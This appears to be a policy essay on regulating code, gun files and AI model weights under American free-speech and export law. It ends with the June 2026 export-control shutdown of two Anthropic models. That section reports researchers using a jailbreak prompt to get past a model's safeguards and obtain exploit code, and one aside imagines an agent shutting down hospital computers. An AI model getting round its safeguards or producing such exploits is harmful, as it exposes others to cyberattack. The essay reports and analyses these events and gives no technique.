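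The order bound Corley but not the hundreds of other websites that had copied the program. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem. In 2001 two programmers at MIT published a version of the descrambler of less than 500 bytes, short enough to fit in an email signature. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003. Free media players that can unlock DVDs are still easy to find.

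The same law worked much better against companies. In 2004 a judge in California stopped 321 Studios from selling its popular DVD-copying software, and the firm closed that year. Another judge blocked RealNetworks' copying program in 2009. People could still copy DVDs if they looked for a free program, but they couldn't buy one from a large American company. That may have been enough for the studios, which could tolerate some copying as long as most customers kept buying discs.

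### Gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. Within days the State Department told it to take them down under the same munitions rules that had once covered encryption. The company complied, but users had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times.

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015. According to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*, the courts refused to suspend the government's order during the case, and the Supreme Court declined to step in. In 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to let the company publish. Several states persuaded a judge in Seattle to block that part of the settlement. In 2020 the Commerce Department took over the federal rules and issued a new one that still required a license to post online ready-to-use files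 for a gun's frame or receiver, its main structural part.

Meanwhile, New Jersey had acted separately. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. The law exempted instructions given to registered or licensed gun manufacturers.

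After years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled on 12 February 2026. Writing for a unanimous panel, Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Someone who claims protection has to show that the restriction affects a use of the code that communicates ideas. Judges should consider:

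- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how the writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine;
- the purpose of the code;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because a score has no purely functional use and can't make a machine carry out a task. She also borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank isn't speech, even if it may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. If code deserved protection merely because someone could learn from it, laws against distributing computer viruses would be constitutionally suspect too.

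The company lost because its complaint was too vague. The complaint listed file types and asserted that the files had technical, artistic and political value, but it didn't explain which files could program a printer or what they expressed. The trial judge had invited the company to add these details, but the company declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would be constitutional if they were.

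Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to take the case and resolve a conflict between the Third Circuit's ruling and the Sixth Circuit's in *Junger*. On the company's reading, the Sixth Circuit first treats communicative code as speech, then considers its function when testing the restriction. The Third Circuit considers function earlier, when deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all. The conflict is real, and the choice of approach could decide cases in which a publisher can say little about what a file expresses. New Jersey chose not to reply until the Court asked it to, and filed its opposition on 25 November. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), showed no decision after that.

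New Jersey's law has changed how Defense Distributed operates. The company resumed online distribution in 2020 but now screens customers to exclude people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States. Screening does little about existing copies, since the company says its earlier releases led to millions of downloads.

In February 2026 California sued several other groups that distribute gun files, including the Gatalog Foundation. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Florida Company Over ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprints* reports that state prosecutors said they had built a working handgun using code from Gatalog's website. Some of the defendants responded by suing in Florida, where CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) asks a federal court to stop California from applying its laws to publishing, receiving and viewing files. States are still trying to restrict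 the files, and six tightened their rules on homemade guns in 2026, according to News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*.

### From gun files to printers

Some states have also moved to regulate the printers themselves. In May 2026 New York enacted the first American law meant to make 3D printers block gun parts. The blocking software would compare each design with a library of firearm parts and reject close matches (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*). The requirement won't start before 2029, and New York can delay it further if its experts find that the technology isn't ready.

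California followed in September. Its law exempts existing printers, and its main requirement can't begin until ASTM, a standards organisation, acts (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). More than 3 million 3D printers exist worldwide, so the exemption covers many machines.

The head of a printing trade association told Lieb that his group supports the laws but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. EFF adds that criminals can build their own printers from widely available equipment. Blocking may still deter casual users, but it could also reject harmless objects such as pipes that resemble gun parts. Nobody can judge the effect of blocking on crime before the rules start.

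There is some evidence that regulating other homemade guns works. Police across the country submitted about 1,600 recovered privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Many people assembled such guns from kits. Federal regulators tightened the rules on kits in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld the federal rule in 2025. In California, which also tightened its own law, recoveries of untraceable crime guns fell 37 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

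The kit rules may explain part of that fall, but the same announcement reports that gun homicides in California dropped 19 percent in 2025, slightly more than the 17 percent drop in recovered untraceable guns that year. A general decline in violence could therefore account for much of the fall in recovered guns. The national figures also don't separate printed guns from guns made with kits.

### Whether code can be regulated

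| Restriction | Did the law allow it? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Posting PGP online | No court decided | No; the program was already abroad |
| Exporting Karn's disk | A trial judge said yes; the appeals court did not decide | Hardly; the same code could leave the country in a book |
| Publishing Bernstein's code | The trial judge and a panel said no, but the panel's opinion was withdrawn; no ruling on the later rules | It held him back, but people abroad had other strong encryption |
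| Posting Junger's code | The appeals court called source code protected but did not rule on the restriction | It held him back until the rules changed |
| Selling strong encryption abroad | These cases did not decide | Largely, for mass-market products, until 2000 |
| Posting DeCSS | Yes | It bound Corley, but copies spread |
| Posting the Liberator, under federal rules | The courts refused to suspend the order; the government later settled | No; users had already copied the files |
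| Giving gun files to unlicensed people in New Jersey | So far, though a Supreme Court petition is pending | Partly; one company screens customers, but copies remain elsewhere |

The common lesson is wrong about American law. *Corley* upheld a ban on posting code even though the court called that code speech, and New Jersey's law is still in force. Other judges have found the rulings for Bernstein persuasive, but the only appeals-court opinion in his favour has no legal force. *Junger* gives publishers more protection than the Third Circuit does, though a restriction could survive under either approach.

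In practice, the lesson holds for files that are already public. PGP, DeCSS and the Liberator had all spread before anyone tried to stop them, and neither a criminal investigation nor a court order recovered the copies. Bernstein and Junger, by contrast, each asked for permission first, and the licensing rules held back their code for years, at least from the audiences they wanted to reach. Both were law-abiding academics whom officials could easily identify, and restricting their code did little for national security because other programmers could also write strong encryption.

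Controls on products lasted longer mainly because companies have customers, bank accounts and offices. Netscape couldn't sell its strongest browser abroad unnoticed, and 321 Studios couldn't continue as an anonymous website. A company also has less reason than an activist to break the law on principle. Product controls therefore limited ordinary use but usually didn't stop people determined to get the code.

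Whether that is enough depends on the rule's purpose. Film studios can tolerate a minority of customers who copy discs, and an intelligence agency gains if most foreigners use weak encryption. A rule against biological weapons could fail if a single capable group evaded it.

### How model weights differ

Size is the most obvious difference. The example model's terabyte of weights is about two billion times as large as the shortest DVD descrambler. Printing the weights at 1,500 bytes a page would take about 670,000 volumes of 1,000 pages each, so nobody could smuggle them out in a book or fit them on a T-shirt. People can still copy the file online within hours.

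The cost of making a model matters more. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, and a teenager with two collaborators produced DeCSS. Even if the authorities had removed every copy of either program, another programmer could have written a replacement. A programmer can't replace a frontier model this way, because training a new one takes thousands of chips.

Few companies can afford that, so a government that acts before publication has far fewer people to watch than officials had when they tried to control encryption. A rule that stopped one leading developer from publishing could keep a set of weights private, as the licensing rules kept back Bernstein's code, and amateurs could not produce a substitute. The encryption cases are therefore weak evidence that controls imposed before publication must fail.

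These cases are better evidence that foreign developers can supply what American rules restrict. Those rules couldn't stop a Swiss team from designing a good encryption method, and they can't stop Moonshot from publishing model weights in Beijing. Few developers can build capable models, but some of them are outside Washington's control.

Running weights also takes more equipment than running the older programs did. PGP and DeCSS ran on home computers, and some 3D printers cost only a few hundred dollars. The example model needs a few AI chips to run at a useful speed, which gives governments hardware control they never had over encryption. But that control mostly limits large operations, because a small group can rent the few chips it needs. A hardware rule would therefore leave some users of published weights as free as the people who downloaded PGP.

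## Whether weights and outputs are protected speech

The appeals courts in *Junger* and *Corley* treated computer code as speech, and opponents of limits on open models want judges to treat model weights the same way. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to a federal inquiry, argued that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models. Rozenshtein reports that a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla told the same inquiry that courts might object to export controls on weights. The argument has four steps:

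1. Computer code can be speech.
2. Model weights are like code.
3. A limit on publishing weights therefore restricts speech.
4. The limit must therefore pass a harder constitutional test than an ordinary safety rule.

The first step is fairly secure but doesn't prove much, because courts accept that code can be speech but not that it always is. Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech. The Court could take up the question in the pending New Jersey gun-file case.

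### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

An ordinary safety rule needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and courts nearly always uphold it. A rule that restricts speech has to pass one of two harder tests.

Strict scrutiny applies mainly to content-based laws, which single out speech for its subject or point of view. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts little speech beyond what that interest requires. Most laws fail this test. In Mark and Scher's example, a state law banning images of cannabis from public service announcements would face strict scrutiny, but one banning all public service announcements from local public television after 10 p.m. would not.

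Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws like the second one, and to laws against conduct that happens to express something. Such a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to expression, but the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method available, as Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out. In the leading case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a protester who had burned his draft card. The government needed people to keep their cards, whatever they meant by burning them.

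The fourth step of the argument is less decisive than it looks, because a restriction on weights could survive heightened review. In *Corley*, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a ban on posting code. Mark and Scher add that in 2008 a judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor, despite the engineer's argument that code is speech.

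Some security laws can survive even a more demanding test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent applies better to a model that helps people make biological weapons than to one that might escape human control, a risk some judges may find too speculative.

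### Whether weights are like code

The second step is the weakest. No person writes the weights, and Rozenshtein points out that even a skilled engineer can't say what they mean, while anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code of a small model. People also use source code to explain ideas to one another, but they use weights mainly to make a machine turn a prompt into an answer.

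That makes weights look more like object code. *Corley* counted object code as speech too, but weights are much harder to read. According to Lawfare, a group of leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

Researchers do learn from weights by taking models apart. But Orin Kerr, whose bank-robbery comparison Judge Krause borrowed, had earlier argued that an object isn't speech just because people can learn from it. The best way to explain a new padlock, he said, might be to let someone dismantle it, since that would teach more than any book. Everything conveys information about itself in this way, however, and if that were enough to make an object speech, he argued, the First Amendment would cover all objects and all acts.

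Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them in readable text, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans contain both expressive architecture and purely functional lift shafts. They class the weights as functional, and so unprotected, because nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also call weights predominantly functional, and they regard sharing them as conduct.

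This division is awkward for security because a scientific paper describing a better training method would get much stronger protection than the weights, even if the method would help a rival state more.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that a language model's weights have a stronger claim to protection than algorithms do. He describes algorithms as instructions, which courts have often let governments restrict, and weights as data representing an enormous body of human speech that developers choose with care. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, so he thinks the weights express a point of view, much as an anthology does. He would apply strict scrutiny to any law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models.

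Paradis also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc, and music has no literal meaning, but the First Amendment protects both recordings and music. The compact disc is an imperfect comparison, because a player reproduces a performance somebody recorded, while a model mostly produces text that nobody put into it. Paradis concedes that weights abstract from their sources far more than a recording does.

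His argument from selection is better. The Supreme Court has accepted that a company can express itself by using software to select from other people's speech, which helps a developer that can't have judged every passage in its training data. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to read the example model's 20 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning weakens the comparison with an anthology, because a model that learns to break into networks by trial and error gets that skill partly from its own attempts.

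Paradis limits his claim to language models. He assumes that a model of protein folding gets the same protection as scientific data. His main argument would therefore not cover models trained on DNA and other biological sequences, which are among the models that worry biologists most.

Someone could still defend publishing any weights as scientific data. Rozenshtein answers that even if data are protected, people use weights mainly to run a model, not as a description of the world. Primary use is a difficult test to apply to something like the genome of a dangerous virus, which biologists read as data but a machine can also turn into DNA. A judge might have to ask who published the file and for whom.

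Krause considered questions of this kind in her opinion in the gun-file case. Under her approach, a laboratory that published weights so that other scientists could study how a model reasons might be able to show an expressive use, but this would be harder for a company that published the same file for businesses to run. Weights are easy to copy, however, so a rule that allowed publication for research would in practice allow it for everyone.

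### What a limit on publication restricts

The third step fails if the law concerns what weights do rather than what they express. Lawfare takes this view of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have restricted the release of a model if its developer could not reasonably rule out certain extreme dangers, whatever opinions the model expressed. Lawfare compares such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

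The rule might still affect people who want to use the model. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game by banning its object code. But he notes that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

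That answer is strong for ordinary users but weaker for people whose lawful questions hosted models refuse, because an open model might be their only way to get the information. A limit that covered only models with proven dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than a general ban, because most of these people could still use an older open model.

Publishing weights can also be a protest, for instance against AI regulation. Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would apply to such a protest but that the government could still win, as it did against a man who burned his draft card.

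### Why a licence is harder to defend than a punishment

Even if Congress could punish a developer for publishing dangerous weights, it might not be able to require a licence to publish them. A prosecutor has to prove a case in court after publication, but a licensing official can keep a work from the public just by refusing permission or taking too long. Officials also have reason to be overcautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom notice a harmless work that never appeared. American courts therefore treat prior restraints with more suspicion than later penalties.

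The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1971, when it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Some justices in the majority thought the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an order against publication only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

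The government has met such a standard at least once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

Weights are a difficult case for this doctrine. Published copies are permanent, so any harm could well be irreparable. But the harm would rarely be direct or immediate, because someone would first have to download the model and carry out an attack.

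Mark and Scher think a licensing system could avoid Stewart's standard. They distinguish a classic prior restraint, which is an outright order not to publish, from an administrative one, in which a developer applies for permission under fixed rules. A law that classified AI research as secret would be a classic restraint and very hard to defend. Requiring a licence to release models would be an administrative restraint, which courts allow if the procedure is fair.

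The main precedent on fair procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction although the state agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Court required three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the film is unprotected.
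- Any restraint before the court rules must last only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant or the message.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any system that licenses them. This is a sensible precaution because it gives the system a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and developers get a fair hearing either way.

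A licence with the *Freedman* safeguards might give the agency 30 days to test a model against published criteria. To hold the model back for longer, the agency would have to sue the developer and persuade a judge, who would have another 30 days to decide. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could publish.

The last rule carries the most risk for model weights, because if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release a file that nobody can recall. When a film slipped past Maryland's censors, they could still seek a conviction and perhaps stop further showings. Congress could reduce this risk by having the tests start during training, as long as the agency had the staff to do them. Judges could examine secret evidence about weapons in private, though the developer's lawyers would need some way to challenge it.

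The government might not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large park events without them, because the permit rules did not depend on what people would say there. Mark and Scher think some safety tests might qualify for the same treatment. The city still needed standards definite enough for a court to review, and a licence for model weights would too.

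The federal government's current practice would have trouble meeting that condition. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) describes a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published by October, and asks which models it covers. The government can reply that review is voluntary, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from Rhode Island in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The state's commission had only "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable, while mentioning its power to recommend prosecution.

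Regulation also faces legal obstacles besides free speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to require clear authority from Congress before an agency licenses models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Who speaks when a hosted model answers

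Users of a hosted model receive text, not the weights. This makes the speech claim stronger in one way, because anyone can read the text, but it is hard to say whose speech it is.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of them, took his own life. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando denied the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She left that question open for a later stage and let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

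Conway took her main idea from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. That passage was guidance for the lower courts and not strictly necessary to the result. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. Conway had the same doubt about a chatbot's answers.

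Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* gives the fullest argument for that doubt. Salib argues that a language model's outputs are not the developer's speech, because the developer builds the model to produce nearly any statement, including ones the developer doesn't know or would reject, whereas a video game designer has a story to tell. The outputs are not the user's speech either, since people ask questions to get something they have not already thought of. The model itself has no constitutional rights. A corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the corporation isn't either.

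Salib would still give outputs some protection, because people have an interest in reading them and writers use models as tools for their own speech. A law that burdened reading would need a legitimate and genuine purpose, and one that burdened writers' use of models would face intermediate scrutiny. He wants to avoid strict scrutiny because he thinks the most effective safety laws have to apply broadly and well before any harm occurs, and strict scrutiny tends to defeat such laws.

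TechFreedom, a think tank that usually opposes internet regulation, published a reply to this view in March 2026, Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026). Barthold argues that if Americans may receive propaganda from a hostile government, they may also receive answers from a machine, even though no human is speaking. He also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book he sold, because a frightened bookseller would stock fewer books for the public to buy. A developer facing vague duties might likewise make its model refuse too much.

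Barthold also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select the training text, decide what behaviour to reward and write the rules for refusals. When Google's Gemini produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed the system. He rejects Barrett's test as unworkable, because a painter who splatters paint doesn't choose where each drop lands. He also complains that other judges, including some on the Ninth Circuit, have treated her question as if she had answered it.

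The argument about editorial choice is convincing when a developer decides how its model should discuss abortion or immigration, but less so when the model has a dangerous ability that the developer never wanted and tried to remove. A company can hardly call a recipe for a pathogen its own message if it instructs the model not to provide one. The reader's right doesn't depend on what the company intended, so it is the stronger basis for protecting outputs.

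Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as human speech amplified by a tool, without giving the model any rights. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) thinks current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, but considers this a failing. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting companies' editorial control, which can obstruct laws meant to protect democratic debate.

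### Safety tests, values and disclosure

A licensing law could face strict scrutiny if evaluators fail a model because of the content of its text. Mark and Scher take this risk seriously, since a test for help with biological weapons has to examine the content of the answers. They recommend naming the dangerous information precisely and copying the risk categories that leading companies already use, so that a court can see the law is narrow. Lawfare adds that courts have long allowed restrictions on speech that is part of a crime. Paradis defends strict scrutiny for weights but thinks the government could forbid AI systems from generating instructions for murder or drug manufacture.

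Some dangerous outputs are closer to actions than to speech. An agent might shut down a hospital's computers by sending text commands, but few people would argue that the First Amendment protects a human hacker who does the same. The line between speech and action is harder to draw in testing, because one round of training can change both how a model acts and how it talks.

The disagreement is much sharper over rules that concern opinions. Lawfare, which defends safety laws, agrees that courts would rightly strike down a ban on AI systems criticising the government. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that the First Amendment also impedes regulation of what developers write in the documents that set out their models' values. This matters for safety because these documents strongly influence how a model behaves. Courts would probably allow a law requiring developers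 to test whether a model deceives its users, but they would almost certainly strike down one dictating which political values to teach it.

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Barthold would oppose such a rule for models the public uses, but thinks it might be constitutional for the government's own models. That helps explain why purchasing rules have been the easiest way for Washington to restrict Chinese models.

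Regulating the company doesn't entirely avoid the First Amendment problem, because a duty to publish information compels the company to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) argues that state disclosure laws may violate the First Amendment and calls California an early test case. Courts are usually lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product, such as the number of incidents in a year, but stricter when it requires opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requiring a company to publish an incident count is therefore legally safer than requiring it to publish a judgement about catastrophic risk, and requiring a confidential report to a regulator is probably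 safer than either.

### Chips, weights and hosted models compared

| Rule | Possible speech claim | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to export chips | Very little | Ordinary review |
| Cap on the size of a training run | Making a language model is expressive | Ordinary or intermediate; Paradis would apply strict scrutiny |
| Duty to guard unpublished weights | Very little, since the developer wants to keep them secret | Ordinary review |
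| Licence to publish weights | Weights are speech, and users have a right to receive them | Ordinary if weights are not speech; otherwise at least intermediate, with procedural safeguards |
| Safety approval for a hosted model | The developer edits the model, and users have a right to its answers | Intermediate, or strict if the test turns on what the text says |
| Rule about a model's opinions | The government is choosing between points of view | Strict |

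Chip rules raise the fewest free-speech claims because a chip carries no message. Mark and Scher treat hardware as entirely outside the First Amendment. A customs officer can apply an export threshold to a chip without considering what any model will output, and the same chip can run a weather forecast or a chatbot.

The exemption has limits. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out newspapers and, by not taxing the first $100,000 of supplies, left only a few large ones paying. A developer could compare that tax to a law that limited computing only for language models, and only for the biggest companies. But export controls cover chips for many purposes, and the government can cite the risks of large models to explain a high threshold. The comparison is therefore weak unless officials use chip licences to punish a developer for its views.

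Rules on weights and rules on hosted models are harder to rank by legal risk. The claim that weights are speech is weaker than the claim that a model's answers are, but a licensing requirement for weights stops publication completely, while the provider of a hosted model can often satisfy a regulator by adding a filter. A narrow safety test for hosted models probably faces less risk in court than a broad ban on publishing weights, but a rule about the opinions a hosted model expresses faces more.

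### Chinese models and foreign law

Moonshot can't claim First Amendment rights for what it does in Beijing, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. But Americans who want to download Kimi K3 can make their own First Amendment claim, as the plaintiff in *Lamont* did when he wanted to receive *Peking Review*. This is one reason to doubt that the federal government could ban downloads.

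In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating it in the United States. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's aim of keeping American users' data from China. The precedent fits a Chinese company's hosted service, which receives its users' data, but fits downloaded weights poorly, because a model on a private machine need not send anything to its developer. To restrict weights, the government would have to rely on another danger, such as help with cyberattacks.

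The emergency-powers law behind many American sanctions doesn't let the president ban trade in "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked an earlier attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A company that wanted to distribute Chinese weights could argue that they are informational materials even if they are not speech under the Constitution.

These obstacles arise largely from American law. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions necessary in a democratic society, and it expressly permits states to license broadcasters and cinemas. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints closely but does not presume that they are unlawful. A developer could still challenge an order from the European Commission to withdraw a model, but would argue mainly about whether the order was proportionate.

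China's constitution also mentions freedom of speech, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it. China can therefore make a provider test its model for politically unacceptable answers, a requirement that would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States. If Beijing adopts the export controls it is reportedly considering for advanced weights, Chinese developers won't be able to have them struck down in court on free-speech grounds.

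## The June 2026 shutdown of two deployed Anthropic models

In June 2026, the United States used export law to stop Anthropic from serving two of its models to foreigners, the main test so far of government control over a running model. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was open only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

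At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that they were down by midnight.

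Mythos 5 came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, but that day it was still coordinating with the government over their access. The next day Fable 5 returned, and Anthropic announced that access to Mythos 5 was back too.

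In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these promises, and that the withdrawal letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and offers no hearing or appeal.

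### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government treated this as a grave failure. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing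 body (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.

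Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the material Amazon extracted would have been little use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on an easy task might also work on a harder one, where this model was better than its rivals. Anthropic answers that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The two accounts contradict each other on whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, who opposed the order, points out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that no public evidence shows which is true.

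Anthropic fixed the reported problem within three weeks by training a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

### The legal basis of the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said they don't have to approve "is informed" letters and had not reviewed this one.

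The letter cited as legal authority a regulation that BIS uses to keep items from reaching military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia and several other countries. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The regulation matches the stated danger better than it supports an order this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give some reason to fear that foreign military intelligence would use them. But the regulation targets particular countries, while the order covered foreign persons of every nationality. Commerce could reply that a spy can open an account from anywhere under a false name. Even so, Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require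 a licence for every foreign person.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

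It is also unclear whether a model is something these rules control. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick's letter never identified that other item. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule avoided part of this problem by controlling model weights, whereas the letter named the models themselves.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

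When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only text crosses the border, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. A 1,000-token answer from the example model would be about 4 kilobytes, so its terabyte of weights is roughly 250 million times as large.

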